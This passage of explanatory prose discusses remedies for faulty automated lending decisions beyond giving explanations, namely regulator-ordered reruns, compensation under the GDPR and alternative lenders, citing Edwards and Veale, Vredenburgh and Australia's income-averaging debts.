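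Edwards and Veale recommend measures that do not rely on the applicant, including assessments of a system's likely impact before anyone uses it, judicial review, and agencies that act on behalf of users. These suit faults that affect many people. If a regulator found that the lender had wrongly used postcodes, it could order the lender to rerun all 800 refused applications with the effect of postcode removed. If 60 of them then reached 0.80, the lender could offer those people loans without waiting for them to understand what had happened and complain.

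Some applicants would no longer need the loan. One might have borrowed £10,000 elsewhere at an interest rate five percentage points higher, paying about £500 more a year. Compensation could return that money, which a better explanation would not do, and the GDPR already gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the law. In Australia, publicity about income averaging helped some people challenge their debts individually, but legal action was needed to end the scheme, refund the debts and win compensation for a large group.

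Even with these remedies, people would sometimes still need explanations. Rerunning the applications would not help the woman whose bank had recorded missed payments by mistake, because her record would be wrong in the second run too. She would have to learn that the record counted against her, or at least see her file, before she could ask for a correction. Being refused would also matter less if she could go to another lender that used a different model. Vredenburgh suggests that creating more routes to a loan or a job is sometimes better than giving people ever more detailed advice about how to get through the only one.
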